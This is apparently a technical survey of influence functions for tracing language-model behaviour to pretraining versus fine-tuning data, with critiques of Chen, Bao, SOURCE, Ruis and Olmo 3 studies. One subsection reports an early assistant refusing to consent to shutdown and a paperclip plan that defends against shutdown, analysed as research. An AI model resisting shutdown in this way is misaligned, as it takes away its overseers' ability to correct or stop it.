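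The leftover gradient is likely to be small if fine-tuning hardly moved the model, and post-training often moves parameters very little. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The average relative change ranged from 0.6% in Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6% in Llama-3.2-1B, and was under 5% in six of the eight pairs. In four model families, the base model's loss on Wikipedia text was only 0.04 to 0.09 lower than the tuned model's. Reinforcement learning can move parameters even less. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a relative change of about 0.14% in two Qwen models, well below the change from supervised fine-tuning. Developers can also limit the movement. Bethune and colleagues found that replacing 1% of the fine-tuning data with pretraining text prevented most of the forgetting.

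Continued pretraining can change a model much more than post-training does. The parameters of code and math models that started from Qwen2.5 base models had changed by at least 30%, and Wang found that blending them with the base model's parameters raised the loss by 6.7 to 7.8. Midtraining is also continued pretraining, so Olmo 3 may have changed much more between an early training document and the finished assistant than it did during post-training alone.

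Some direct evidence suggests that rankings can survive fine-tuning. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) scored the examples used to fine-tune GPT-2, once with the pretrained model and once with the fine-tuned one. The scores' correlation with the results of retraining was 0.18 for the pretrained model and 0.16 for the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning again on the top 60% of examples gave similar results with either set of scores, and both beat a random selection. The choice of checkpoint mattered little here, but both correlations are low, and the test ranked fine-tuning examples, not pretraining documents. For pretraining documents, Bao and colleagues found only a small gap between single-stage and multi-stage scores when they used heavy damping.

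The naive score is most defensible for picking candidate documents from a single corpus, when the model kept its output layer and its pretraining loss barely rose. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a document made a behavior more or less likely, or for comparing pretraining with fine-tuning. A small average change in the parameters is less reassuring than it seems, because developers tend to ask about behaviors that fine-tuning visibly changed, and those probably depend on the parameters that moved most.

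## Influence functions that span more than one training stage

To score a pretraining document for a fine-tuned model, an influence function has to estimate how far the document moved the base model's parameters and how much of that movement remained after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues published formulas for this in 2020, with separate treatments for fine-tuning that freezes the pretrained layers and fine-tuning that updates them.

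### When fine-tuning freezes the shared layers

In the frozen case, shared layers with weights W turn an input into features, and an output layer with weights U turns those features into pretraining predictions. Pretraining chooses W and U to minimize the average loss J_pt(W, U), after which developers discard U. Fine-tuning then holds W fixed and trains a new output layer, with weights V, to minimize J_ft(W, V).

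Give a pretraining example z a small extra weight ε. The single-stage formula gives the resulting movement of W and U:

d(W, U)/dε = −H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z).

H_pt is the Hessian of the pretraining loss over both groups of weights, because the old output layer would have adjusted along with the shared layers. The remaining steps use only the W entries of the result.

Fine-tuning now works with slightly different features, so it settles on a slightly different V. The gradient of J_ft with respect to V is zero at the best V, and it must still be zero after W has moved. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives

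H_VV · dV/dε + H_VW · dW/dε = 0, and therefore dV/dε = −H_VV⁻¹ H_VW · dW/dε.

H_VV is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss in the new weights. H_VW contains mixed second derivatives, which measure how the gradient for V changes as W moves. The behavior f depends on both groups, so the chain rule gives

df/dε = ∇_W fᵀ · dW/dε + ∇_V fᵀ · dV/dε.

The W term is the effect of the changed features with the output layer held fixed, and the V term is the effect of refitting that layer. These two effects can cancel. Suppose W and V are single numbers, the model's output is their product, and fine-tuning adjusts V until the output is 2. If W is 1, V ends at 2. A document that raises W to 1.01 would add 0.02 to the output through the features, but fine-tuning then lowers V to about 1.98, which removes the added 0.02. The document changes the base model but has no effect on the fine-tuned model's output.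 In a real network, the new output layer can undo the rescaling of a feature, but it can't restore information that the shared layers have lost.

Chen and colleagues use conjugate gradients to avoid building the Hessians. This iterative method finds H⁻¹b by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H. Each query requires two such solves, one per stage, after which scoring a pretraining example requires only its gradient. In one experiment with small photographs, they scored the whole pretraining set in 230 seconds on a single processor.

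### A penalty that ties the fine-tuned weights to the pretrained ones

Developers of chat assistants usually update every weight during fine-tuning, and the derivation above then fails. The pretrained weights are only a starting point, and nothing in the fine-tuning loss refers to them. To represent the model's dependence on that starting point, Chen and colleagues add a penalty on distance. For a model that keeps all its weights, and with the factor of ½ that Bao and colleagues use in their later version, the fine-tuned parameters minimize

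J_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖².

The constant α sets how strongly the penalty holds the parameters near their pretrained values, θ_pt. Developers do not normally train with this penalty. It stands in for whatever kept the fine-tuned model close to its starting point.

Since θ_pt now appears in the fine-tuning problem, we can differentiate through it. At the minimum,

∇J_ft(θ_ft) + α(θ_ft − θ_pt) = 0.

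Extra weight on z moves θ_pt, and θ_ft has to move with it to keep the sum at zero:

(H_ft + αI) · dθ_ft/dε = α · dθ_pt/dε.

Putting in the single-stage formula for dθ_pt/dε gives

influence of z on f = −α ∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt).

The document's gradient and the pretraining curvature now come from the base model, where the document had its effect, and not from the finished assistant as in the naive formula. Along a direction in which the fine-tuning loss has curvature σ, the fraction of an earlier shift that survives is

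α / (σ + α).

This fraction is close to 1 where the fine-tuning data hardly constrain the model and close to 0 where they constrain it tightly.

In the earlier one-parameter example, the fine-tuning curvature is 1, so the carried fraction is α/(1 + α). Ten fine-tuning steps left 0.349 of the original shift, and α = 0.535 gives the same fraction. The score of the pretraining example at 0.7 is then 0.349 × (−0.3) = −0.105, which is the true effect, whereas the naive score was +0.351.

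However, this value of α was chosen with the answer already known. After 50 steps, the right value would be about 0.005. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.01, but their penalty lacks the factor of ½, so their value corresponds to 0.02 here. They do not derive it from the length or learning rate of the fine-tuning run.

### Tests on small image classifiers

Chen and colleagues tested the formulas on two datasets of small images. For CIFAR-10, they pretrained a network to tell birds from frogs, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 images from the other eight classes. For MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, they pretrained on the digits 0 to 3 and fine-tuned on the other six. They added up each pretraining image's scores over the fine-tuning test set, removed the image, retrained, and compared the predicted change in loss with the actual change.

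| Test | Correlation with the actual change |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shared layers frozen | 0.62 |
| MNIST, shared layers frozen | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, shared layers updated | 0.40 |
| MNIST, frozen, all Hessians replaced by identity matrices | 0.17 |

The drop from 0.47 to 0.17 on MNIST is good evidence that the curvature terms are worth computing. The drop from 0.62 to 0.40 on CIFAR-10 is unsurprising because a penalty replaces the real fine-tuning process.

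These correlations come from a less demanding test than retraining from scratch. After removing an image, Chen and colleagues restarted training from the original trained weights and ran a limited number of steps, only 100 for MNIST. Bae and colleagues warn that this kind of test may measure the effect of extra training instead of the missing example, especially if the model had not converged. Chen and colleagues trained to convergence first, which reduces the problem, but the test still can't show whether training from scratch without the image would have reached a different solution.

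Using the scores to clean the pretraining data helped very little. Removing the 10% of CIFAR-10 pretraining images with the most harmful scores raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 58.15% to 58.36%, while removing a random 10% lowered it to 58.08%. On the 8,000 test images in those eight classes, a gain of 0.21 points is about 17 more correct answers, a difference that a new random seed could easily produce.

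The size of the scores also varied with the fine-tuning task. The average score of a pretraining image was 0.055 in absolute value when fine-tuning repeated the bird-and-frog task, and 0.025 when the new task was telling cars from deer. In another experiment, tripling both the fine-tuning data and the number of steps lowered the average from 0.22 to 0.15. This drop is consistent with the one-parameter example, in which longer fine-tuning erases more of what pretraining did. But both averages are estimates, and the formula has no term for the number of steps. With α fixed, the drop must come from different gradients and curvature at the new checkpoint, so it is weak evidence about how much actual influence declined. Because the amount of data and the number of steps changed together, their effects also can't be separated.

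Chen and colleagues also tried the frozen version on ELMo, an older language model with 93.6 million parameters, and a classifier of political tweets. For a tweet about Jeb Bush's tax cuts, the highest-scoring of the 1,000 sentences scored was about Gordon Brown and the handover of security in five provinces. This result is hard to interpret without retraining. Each sentence took 0.94 seconds to score, so scoring the full corpus of 30 million one at a time would take almost 11 months.

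### Two preconditioned gradients for language models

Bao and colleagues made the penalty version practical for language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They split the formula into two vectors:

- (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ ∇f(θ_ft), which depends on the behavior and the fine-tuned checkpoint
- H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt), which depends on the document and the base checkpoint.

Up to sign and a constant factor, the influence score is the dot product of two vectors, one for the document and one for the behavior. Each vector is a preconditioned gradient, meaning a gradient multiplied by an inverse curvature matrix. A developer could compute the document vectors once and compare them with many behaviors, or with several assistants built from the same base model.

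Bao and colleagues approximate both curvature matrices with EK-FAC, fitting one to the base model on pretraining text and the other to the fine-tuned model on fine-tuning data. In a single-stage test with a model of about 1.6 million parameters, conjugate gradients took 914 seconds to score 500 candidates for one query. EK-FAC took 3.6 seconds after 1.2 hours of preparation, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with those from conjugate gradients. This correlation measures how well the two approximations agree, since the test did not check either one against retraining.

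The penalty requires the fine-tuned parameters to be near the pretrained ones, so Bao and colleagues measured the distance between BLOOM-560m and BLOOMZ-560m, a version fine-tuned on many tasks, and between Pythia-2.8b and dolly-v2-3b, an instruction-following version. In both pairs, the weights moved by at most 8% of their original size. With α at 0.0001, the penalty would add 0.0184 to BLOOMZ's final training loss of 1.6132, and 0.0047 to dolly's loss of 0.8209.

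These small numbers make the penalty plausible but don't show that it describes the training. The derivation also requires the gradient of the fine-tuning loss to cancel the penalty's gradient in every direction at the fine-tuned parameters. A model could stop near its starting point for other reasons, such as a low learning rate, without meeting that condition.

To test whether the scores find the right documents, Bao and colleagues asked BLOOMZ-560m factual questions, such as where a person was born, and ranked encyclopedia sentences by their influence on the correct answer. The candidates for each question were the sentences stating the fact, the top 100 results from a keyword search, 100 sentences with the same answer and 100 random sentences. The model probably learned the facts in pretraining, and fine-tuning apparently taught it to answer questions while adding little knowledge. The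 pretrained BLOOM and the fine-tuned BLOOMZ were about equally good at filling in a missing name in an encyclopedia sentence, with the right name among their top three guesses 25% and 26% of the time. On direct questions, BLOOM scored 5% and BLOOMZ 46%.

The multi-stage score ranked the correct sentences higher than the single-stage score and the other methods did when damping was 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸. At 10⁻⁴ the gap was small, because adding a damping constant much larger than the curvatures makes them all nearly equal, and both scores reduce to plain dot products of gradients. The two scores still use different checkpoints for the document's gradient, but this seems to matter much less than the treatment of curvature.

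Even the best ranking was far from perfect. The benchmark also counts a sentence as correct if it states the fact, whether or not it influenced the model. Chang and colleagues showed that the documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most change a model's answer. For more than half of the questions, BLOOMZ's top three guesses did not include the right answer, so it may have learned nothing from some of the "correct" sentences.

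The dolly-v2-3b case has a similar weakness. When asked where fortune cookies originated, the model wrongly answered China. The most influential Wikipedia article was about fortune cookies, and it states that they are not a Chinese tradition and resemble a cookie made in Kyoto in the 19th century. Bao and colleagues take the article's relevance as a sign that the method works. However, they had already narrowed the candidates to texts similar in meaning to the query, because computing a gradient for every document takes too much computation. An article on the right subject was therefore likely to come first under almost any scoring rule. It is also unclear why an article that contradicts the answer would have made the answer more likely.

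### The constant missing from the published formula

Bao and colleagues keep the α in front of the formula through most of the derivation in their appendix, then drop it. The equation in the main text has no α outside the inverse matrix. They point out that a positive constant does not change the ranking of pretraining documents, which is true as long as every score uses the same α.

The constant does matter for dividing credit between stages. Under the same penalty, extra weight on a fine-tuning example x changes the behavior by

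−∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ_ft).

This expression has no α in front because x acts directly on the fine-tuning loss, while a pretraining document acts only through the penalty, whose strength is α. Dropping the leading α from the pretraining score multiplies every pretraining document's influence by 1/α relative to that of the fine-tuning data.

In the one-parameter example with α = 0.535, the shortened formula gives −0.195 for the pretraining example instead of −0.105. With α = 0.0001, it gives −0.3 instead of −0.00003, an error of a factor of 10,000. Pretraining should have less influence as α shrinks, because the tie between the two models weakens, but the shortened formula's score grows in magnitude.

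Restoring the constant would not be enough, because one would also need to know its value. Bao and colleagues treat the α inside the inverse as part of the damping, which they choose for numerical reasons. Their best results used damping of 10⁻⁶ or less, so α could be no larger than that. Taken literally, an α of 10⁻⁶ means that fine-tuning erased at least 99% of every shift along directions with a curvature of 0.0001 or more. That percentage is a side effect of tuning the method for retrieval, not a measurement of how much pretraining contributed.

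### SOURCE and the boundaries between stages

Bae and colleagues estimate the effect from the training run itself, starting from unrolled differentiation, which follows a small change in one example's weight through every training step. Each time the example appears in a batch, its gradient shifts the parameters slightly. Each later step multiplies the existing shift by (I − ηH), where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian at that step. The final effect is the sum of these shifts after the remaining steps have acted on them. This works for models that never reach a minimum and for any number of training stages. But it requires the parameters from every step, and the largest model Bae and colleagues knew to have been unrolled exactly had 300,000 parameters.

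The SOURCE approximation divides training into consecutive segments and replaces the changing gradients and Hessians within each segment with their averages. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), this assumes that gradients and curvature are stationary within a segment and independent of each other. A boundary between training stages is a natural place to start a new segment, because the data and the loss change there.

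For a segment with K steps, average curvature H and average example gradient g, SOURCE computes

- r = (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g, the movement that the example causes within its own segment
- S = exp(−ηKH), the part of an earlier movement that survives the segment.

The exponential of a matrix is less forbidding than it looks. Along a direction with curvature σ, it multiplies the shift by the ordinary number e^(−ηKσ). For pretraining followed by one fine-tuning stage, the two kinds of score are

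influence of a pretraining document = −∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ S_ft r_pt

influence of a fine-tuning example = −∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ r_ft.

Each additional stage adds another factor of S. In Olmo 3, the score of a forum page from pretraining would contain five of these factors, one each for midtraining, training on long documents, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Multiplying each score by −1/N, with N taken from the example's own stage, gives the predicted effect of deleting that example, and a developer can compare these effects directly across stages.

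The table shows how much of an earlier shift remains after ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1, for different curvatures of the fine-tuning loss.

| Curvature | Ten actual steps | Penalty with α = 0.535 | SOURCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 84% | 90% |
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 9.7% | 0.7% |

We chose α so that the penalty matches the actual steps at a curvature of 1. In the steepest direction, the penalty preserves almost a hundred times too much. SOURCE also preserves too much there, because the exponential is accurate only when the learning rate times the curvature is small, but its absolute error is much smaller.

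The methods differ more when we compare stages. In the one-parameter example, suppose pretraining converged at 1 and SOURCE averages the fine-tuning gradient over all ten steps.

| | Pretraining example at 0.7 | All fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −0.105 | −0.387 |
| Penalty with α = 0.535 | −0.105 | −0.227 |
| Penalty without the outer α | −0.195 | −0.227 |
| SOURCE | −0.110 | −0.412 |

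The true effect of the pretraining example is 27% as large as that of the fine-tuning data. SOURCE also gives 27%. The penalty gives 46% even with the best possible α, because it takes the fine-tuning gradient only at the end, after most of the learning. Without the outer constant, the figure is 86%. A single parameter with constant curvature fits SOURCE's assumptions unusually well, so this result doesn't show how accurate SOURCE would be on a language model. The penalty's error is more informative because it appears even in this easy case.

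SOURCE doesn't require choosing α. The learning rate and number of steps come from the training log, and together they also determine the effective damping, about 1/(ηK). Bae and colleagues derive a version for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter and are used in most language-model training. With the six checkpoints they used in most experiments, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an ordinary influence function. A variant that needs less computation averages the parameters in each segment and computes curvature only once per segment.

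Bae and colleagues also tested the method more strictly than Chen and colleagues had. In one task, a network trained on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. In the other, a larger network trained on photos, cartoons and sketches, then on art paintings. Bae and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the first-stage data, trained 20 models on each, and compared the average results with the predictions. SOURCE's predictions from one training run typically matched the retraining results better than predictions from methods that pool the two stages, even when those methods averaged their scores over ten runs.

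This is the best evidence that a multi-stage formula can predict what happens when first-stage data are missing, but it comes from image classifiers that did much the same task in both stages. Bao and colleagues could not compare their method with SOURCE because its code was not available to them. No test in these three papers involved retraining a language model through both stages.

More recent evidence on language models is less encouraging, although it concerns only one stage. Yu and colleagues included SOURCE in their tests with invented facts. With the usual loss and whole-document scoring, it recovered less than 35% of the documents responsible. The failure is in r, the estimate of a document's effect during its own stage. The test didn't involve the factor S, which can't correct a poor estimate of r.

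SOURCE and the penalty formula both treat the later losses as fixed, which is a problem for later stages of post-training. Direct preference optimization normally compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before that stage, and reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs. Besides changing the starting point of these stages, removing a pretraining document would therefore change their loss or data, an effect the formulas as written leave out.

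### Ignoring the curvature of fine-tuning

Fitting the fine-tuning curvature takes work and requires the fine-tuning data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, left it out when they scored 5 million pretraining documents for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They took the document gradients and curvature from the base models, and the query gradients from versions with supervised fine-tuning, which follow instructions much better. They describe this as assuming that the EK-FAC matrix for fine-tuning is the identity. The score becomes

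−∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt).

In SOURCE's notation, this sets S_ft to the identity matrix, as if fine-tuning erased nothing. The ranking would be the same if fine-tuning erased an equal share of the shift in every direction, because that only multiplies every score by another constant. The ranking is therefore correct as long as the fine-tuning loss is about equally curved in all the directions that matter for the behavior.

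Real losses are seldom like that. Suppose document A raised the log-probability of "your feelings are valid" by 1 during pretraining, along a direction where the fine-tuning curvature is 5. Document B raised it by 0.5, along a direction where the curvature is 0.01. The shortcut ranks A first, but after the ten steps in the table above, A's contribution is 0.001 and B's is 0.495. Such errors are most likely for behaviors that the fine-tuning conversations address directly, because those conversations make the loss steep.

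The shortcut improves on the naive score because it measures the document's gradient before fine-tuning changed the model. In the one-parameter example, it gives −0.3 however long fine-tuning lasts. The sign is correct, but the true effect is −0.105 after ten steps and −0.0015 after 50. A developer can use the shortcut to look for influential documents within the pretraining corpus, but not to estimate what share of a behavior comes from pretraining.

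It is not yet known how much accuracy the shortcut loses. Chen and colleagues got their correlation of 0.17 after replacing the pretraining Hessian as well, so that result overstates the damage from dropping only the fine-tuning one. Bae and colleagues found that accurate curvature mattered, but they compared SOURCE with Hydra, which ignores curvature at every training step and so also leaves out more than the shortcut does. Ruis and colleagues tested EK-FAC by removing influential examples from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and retraining it. Accuracy fell more than after random removals, which supports the scores within one stage but doesn't test the step between stages. The two-stage image experiments could test the shortcut directly with little extra work, by replacing S_ft with the identity, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how far the agreement with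 retraining falls.

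## Which pretraining documents influence reasoning and self-descriptions

To work out (7 − 4) × 7, a language model might recall from its training data that 7 − 4 is 3 and that 3 × 7 is 21, or it might apply a procedure it learned from many pages with other numbers. Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to find out which explanation fits better. They used the shortcut that treats fine-tuning as if it erased nothing.

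### Arithmetic, slopes and facts in Command R

The instruction-tuned 7B and 35B models each answered 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual ones. For the reasoning questions, both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The 7B model also did two-step arithmetic, and the 35B model also solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. Each model could solve at least 80% of a larger set of problems for each of its reasoning tasks. Ruis and colleagues chose factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, so that each model got half of them right. They also wrote 20 control questions per model that look similar but contain their own answers, such as one that gives the slope of a line and then asks for it.

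They ranked 5 million 512-token passages, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, sampled from every batch of pretraining. Each score estimates a passage's influence on the log-probability of the model's whole answer, including the written steps. To compare long answers with short ones, they divided each score by the answer's negative log-probability.

The scores suggest that a passage that helps with one problem also helps with another that requires the same steps, which we wouldn't expect if the models recalled memorized steps. In a post about the work, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues show two problems that require the same steps with different numbers. The scores for these two problems have a correlation of 0.89 across all 5 million passages. For pairs of factual questions, the average correlation was 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B model.

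Some of this agreement comes from formatting. The correlation was only 0.55 for two problems of the same type whose answers were formatted differently, while two control questions that had similar formatting but required no reasoning correlated at 0.38. The average correlation for linear equations was 0.16. The evidence for a shared procedure is therefore good for slopes and rather weak for linear equations.

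Ruis and colleagues also searched the 500 highest-ranked passages for each question, the top 0.01%, for the answer. For factual questions that the model got right, they found the answer 55% of the time for the 7B model and 30% for the 35B model. The 35B model's questions were more obscure, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of model size. For reasoning questions, they found all the steps of an answer only twice for the 7B model and never for the 35B model. Gaps in the sample may partly explain this, since a keyword search of passages ranked below the top 500 found a complete answer to only one more of the 20 arithmetic problems. But for 13 of the 20, that search found the answer to at least one step.

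The high-ranked passages for slope problems often explained the calculation or implemented it in code. At least one such passage was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the 7B model, and for all 20 with the 35B model. Ruis and colleagues manually identified 20 different passages of this kind, 7 with code and 13 with equations.

They also concluded that code is important for mathematical reasoning. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, appeared about ten times as often near the top of the reasoning rankings as in the pretraining data, and other code sources appeared about twice as often. But code was similarly common at the bottom of the rankings, among the passages that made the answers less likely, which weakens this evidence. The control questions also produced much the same mix of sources. The main exception was a source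 that combines arXiv papers and Markdown files, which was overrepresented for real reasoning questions but much less so for the controls.

The two models had the same pretraining data and shared 36 prompts, but their scores for the same prompt had an average correlation of only 0.02. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model learns different things from the same text. Noise would also produce a low correlation, so the scores may be unreliable. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because six of the slope passages reached the top 100 for both models.

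### What the fine-tuning data might have contributed

Ruis and colleagues did not score any fine-tuning data. They justify this with earlier research in which supervised fine-tuning mostly enhanced abilities that models already had. It is unknown whether this was also true of Command R's math, and a ranking of pretraining passages can't show whether it was. The fine-tuning set may well have included worked math problems, and a few dozen of them could have had more effect than a page about slopes that ranked first among 5 million pretraining passages.

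The scored answers also combine a calculation with a way of explaining it. The 7B model begins one arithmetic answer by saying it will evaluate the expression inside the parentheses. Pretraining could have taught the model the calculation, and fine-tuning could have taught it to lay the calculation out in steps. Similar layouts raise the correlations between questions, so some of the apparent agreement about procedure may reflect a style that fine-tuning made uniform. Ruis and colleagues suggest applying their method to the fine-tuning data, which would help separate what the model learned at each stage.

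Pretraining data can include text that looks like an example conversation for fine-tuning, so the two kinds of data aren't always clearly distinct. For the question about the tallest mountain, the 7B model's top-ranked passage came from the pretraining data, but it opens with an instruction to write some trivia questions and then gives a numbered list of them with answers.

Even perfect scores for both datasets would not show whether fine-tuning taught the slope calculation or elicited it. Finding out would require testing the base model, either with suitable prompts or after fine-tuning it on conversations without math.

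### Social reasoning in Olmo 3

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues used the same shortcut in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), which traces the capabilities of the 7B Olmo 3 to its pretraining data. They used a classifier to sort about 1.1 billion web pages and PDFs from Dolma 3 into 24 topics and 24 formats. They then sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of the 576 combinations, such as question-and-answer forums about social life, and averaged the scores within each combination.

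The queries came from four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA asks about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge asks science questions that require reasoning. The other two are parts of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and cover the social sciences and STEM subjects. SocialIQA's 576 averages correlated at most 0.22 with those of any other test, while those of the other three correlated at least 0.53 with one another. Technical documentation had the most positive influence on those three tests. Literature, customer support and pages about social life had a positive influence only on SocialIQA.

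Customer-support pages about literature unexpectedly had the highest average score for SocialIQA, 16 standard deviations above the mean. The category has only about 34,000 documents in all of Dolma 3, and those in the sample average 245 words. It also ranked first in separate tests of moral exceptions and causal judgment, so its score may reflect a general property of short, conversational text.

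A category's average influence per document also differs from its total influence. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the categories by token count, technical and tutorial pages made the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA. These totals come closer to explaining where the model's present ability came from, but the averages are more useful to a developer deciding which kind of document to add.

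To check the scores causally, the team made the base model unlearn selected documents by training it further to raise the loss on those documents while keeping it low on a broad sample of others. For each of the 24 topics, they compared unlearning the 200 documents with the most influence on a test with unlearning 200 random documents from the same topic, and repeated each comparison with three random seeds. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost after unlearning the influential documents than after unlearning the random ones.

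| Test | Median additional loss, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The base model's accuracy on SocialIQA was 80.3% before unlearning, so the effect there is small but fairly clear. The other tests provide little support for the scores. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents hurt performance slightly less than unlearning random ones.

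Matlin and colleagues took their queries from the instruction-tuned model's answers, but ran the unlearning on the base model to keep the test focused on pretraining data. They did not fine-tune the base model after the unlearning. Fine-tuning might have restored the lost 1.6 points, in which case the documents would affect the base model but hardly affect the instruction-tuned model.

### An assistant that refused to be shut down

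In 2023, Grosse and colleagues studied statements that an early version of Anthropic's assistant made about itself. In one conversation, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and replies that it enjoys living and learning.

For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this reply, but little else. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies, and another was about a coalition government in Israel. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which the ship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. The next described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. In a separate search of passages preselected by keyword, the top result was a quarrel among the body parts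 of a chronically ill person.

The same shift appeared in other conversations. When a user asked for a plan to make many paperclips and told the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent, the plan included defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. One influential passage for the small model was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. For the large model, nearly all of the top passages were articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic also tested Korean and Turkish translations of the shutdown conversation. The top ten English passages influenced the translations considerably more in larger models, which suggests that those models had learned something less dependent on exact wording.

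Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions from its training data, probably without planning to protect itself. They call the evidence for this weak. If planning came from small contributions by many passages, none of those passages would need to rank among the most influential.

A more important limit on the conclusion here is that Grosse and colleagues computed every score on pretrained models, although a fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply. The scores show which passages make a pretrained model more likely to continue the conversation in this way. The ranking would be the same whether fine-tuning had raised the probability of the reply from 1% to 50% or lowered it from 50% to 1%.

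Fine-tuning can affect what a model says about itself even on topics the training examples don't cover. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to claim consciousness also expressed preferences about shutdown, deletion and monitoring.

Searches in late 2026 found no influence study of how current assistants describe themselves. Such a study might help explain why some assistants identify themselves as another company's model. The closest recent evidence comes from *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which compares OLMo models at different stages of training. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the models almost never completed a sentence with a chatbot's stock phrase about inner experience. Supervised fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens made that completion about 200 times as likely. The pretraining data contained the phrase, and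 a base model could play a chatbot that denies having experiences when a story required one.

An influence ranking could easily obscure this difference because it compares pretraining passages only with one another. Some passage always ranks first, even if pretraining alone hardly ever produces the behavior. A developer who saw transcripts of older chatbots at the top might conclude that the assistant learned its self-description from the web. Comparing the stages suggests that the model learned a character from web text and that fine-tuning made it answer as that character by default.

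### Small samples, likelihoods and missing retraining tests

The size of the sample affects which kinds of influence a study can find. Suppose the sample contains one document in 200. If 100 documents in the corpus state a fact, there is a 61% chance that the sample includes none of them. If 100,000 documents demonstrate a method, the sample will include about 500 of them. Ruis and colleagues found that the total influence of their passages varied much more across factual questions than across reasoning questions, as one would expect if facts depend on rare documents and methods on common ones.

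They also consider the opposite explanation, that reasoning depends on documents so rare that the sample missed all the important ones. They think this is unlikely because the top passages were clearly relevant and the problems required only simple arithmetic. That seems right for subtraction, but the argument is weaker for self-descriptions, which might depend on a few widely copied texts about a particular chatbot. Anthropic notes that a small fraction of the training data usually accounts for most of the influence, and a small sample can miss much of that fraction.

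Another problem is that the scores measure the probability of one particular answer, while developers care about how often a model does something. In one of the slope problems in Ruis and colleagues' post, both models give the answer with the wrong sign. A passage gets a high score for making that answer more likely, whether or not it helps the model calculate slopes. Similarly, a passage could get a high score for the shutdown reply by making "existing" more likely after "continue," without affecting whether the assistant consents.

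In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the single answer with a direction inside the model that represents a concept, then estimate how training examples affect that concept. The resulting score should depend less on wording. They report that simple approximations of the method match or outperform standard influence functions and run more than 20 times as fast, but get worse when the data differ greatly from those used to develop them. The method is appealing for studying self-descriptions because an assistant can refuse a shutdown in many ways.

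Direct tests of influence functions on language models have had mixed results. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks tested. The researchers blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the fact that parameter changes don't necessarily produce matching changes in behavior.

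Ruis and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples. After they removed 2,000 random examples and trained again, accuracy averaged 57%. It was 43% when they removed the 2,000 examples that a plain product of gradients ranked highest, and 38% when they used the influence function's ranking. On a multiple-choice test, accuracy was 81% after they removed 2,500 of 10,000 examples at random, and 74% after they removed the 2,500 that the influence function ranked highest. These effects are substantial, but they come from removing a quarter of a small fine-tuning set. Ruis and colleagues judged that the same experiment on even a subset of the pretraining data would take too much compute.

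Grosse and colleagues checked their scores only against the local change that their formula approximates, not against retraining, so the scores could miss some effects of training. For example, a passage that alternated English sentences with their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin translation. When each Mandarin sentence came before its English version, the influence dropped to 0.030, about the same as for Mandarin text alone. They could not rule out that a model learns from both orders over a full training run.

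For the slope problems, a direct test would be to remove the tutorials and code from the corpus, train a new base model, repeat the fine-tuning and count the correct answers. The test would also require removing similar pages outside the sample, because they could teach the same method.

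## Experiments that change pretraining data and repeat the later stages

The most direct way to measure the effect of particular pretraining data is to change the data, train a new base model, and repeat the same fine-tuning. If the resulting model behaves differently from the original, the cause is either the changed data or chance. Researchers don't need to approximate a Hessian or estimate how much of an earlier shift fine-tuning erased, because they run the actual fine-tuning on the changed model. They can also test both models before and after post-training, which fills all four cells of the table used earlier for the forum pages and the sympathetic conversations.

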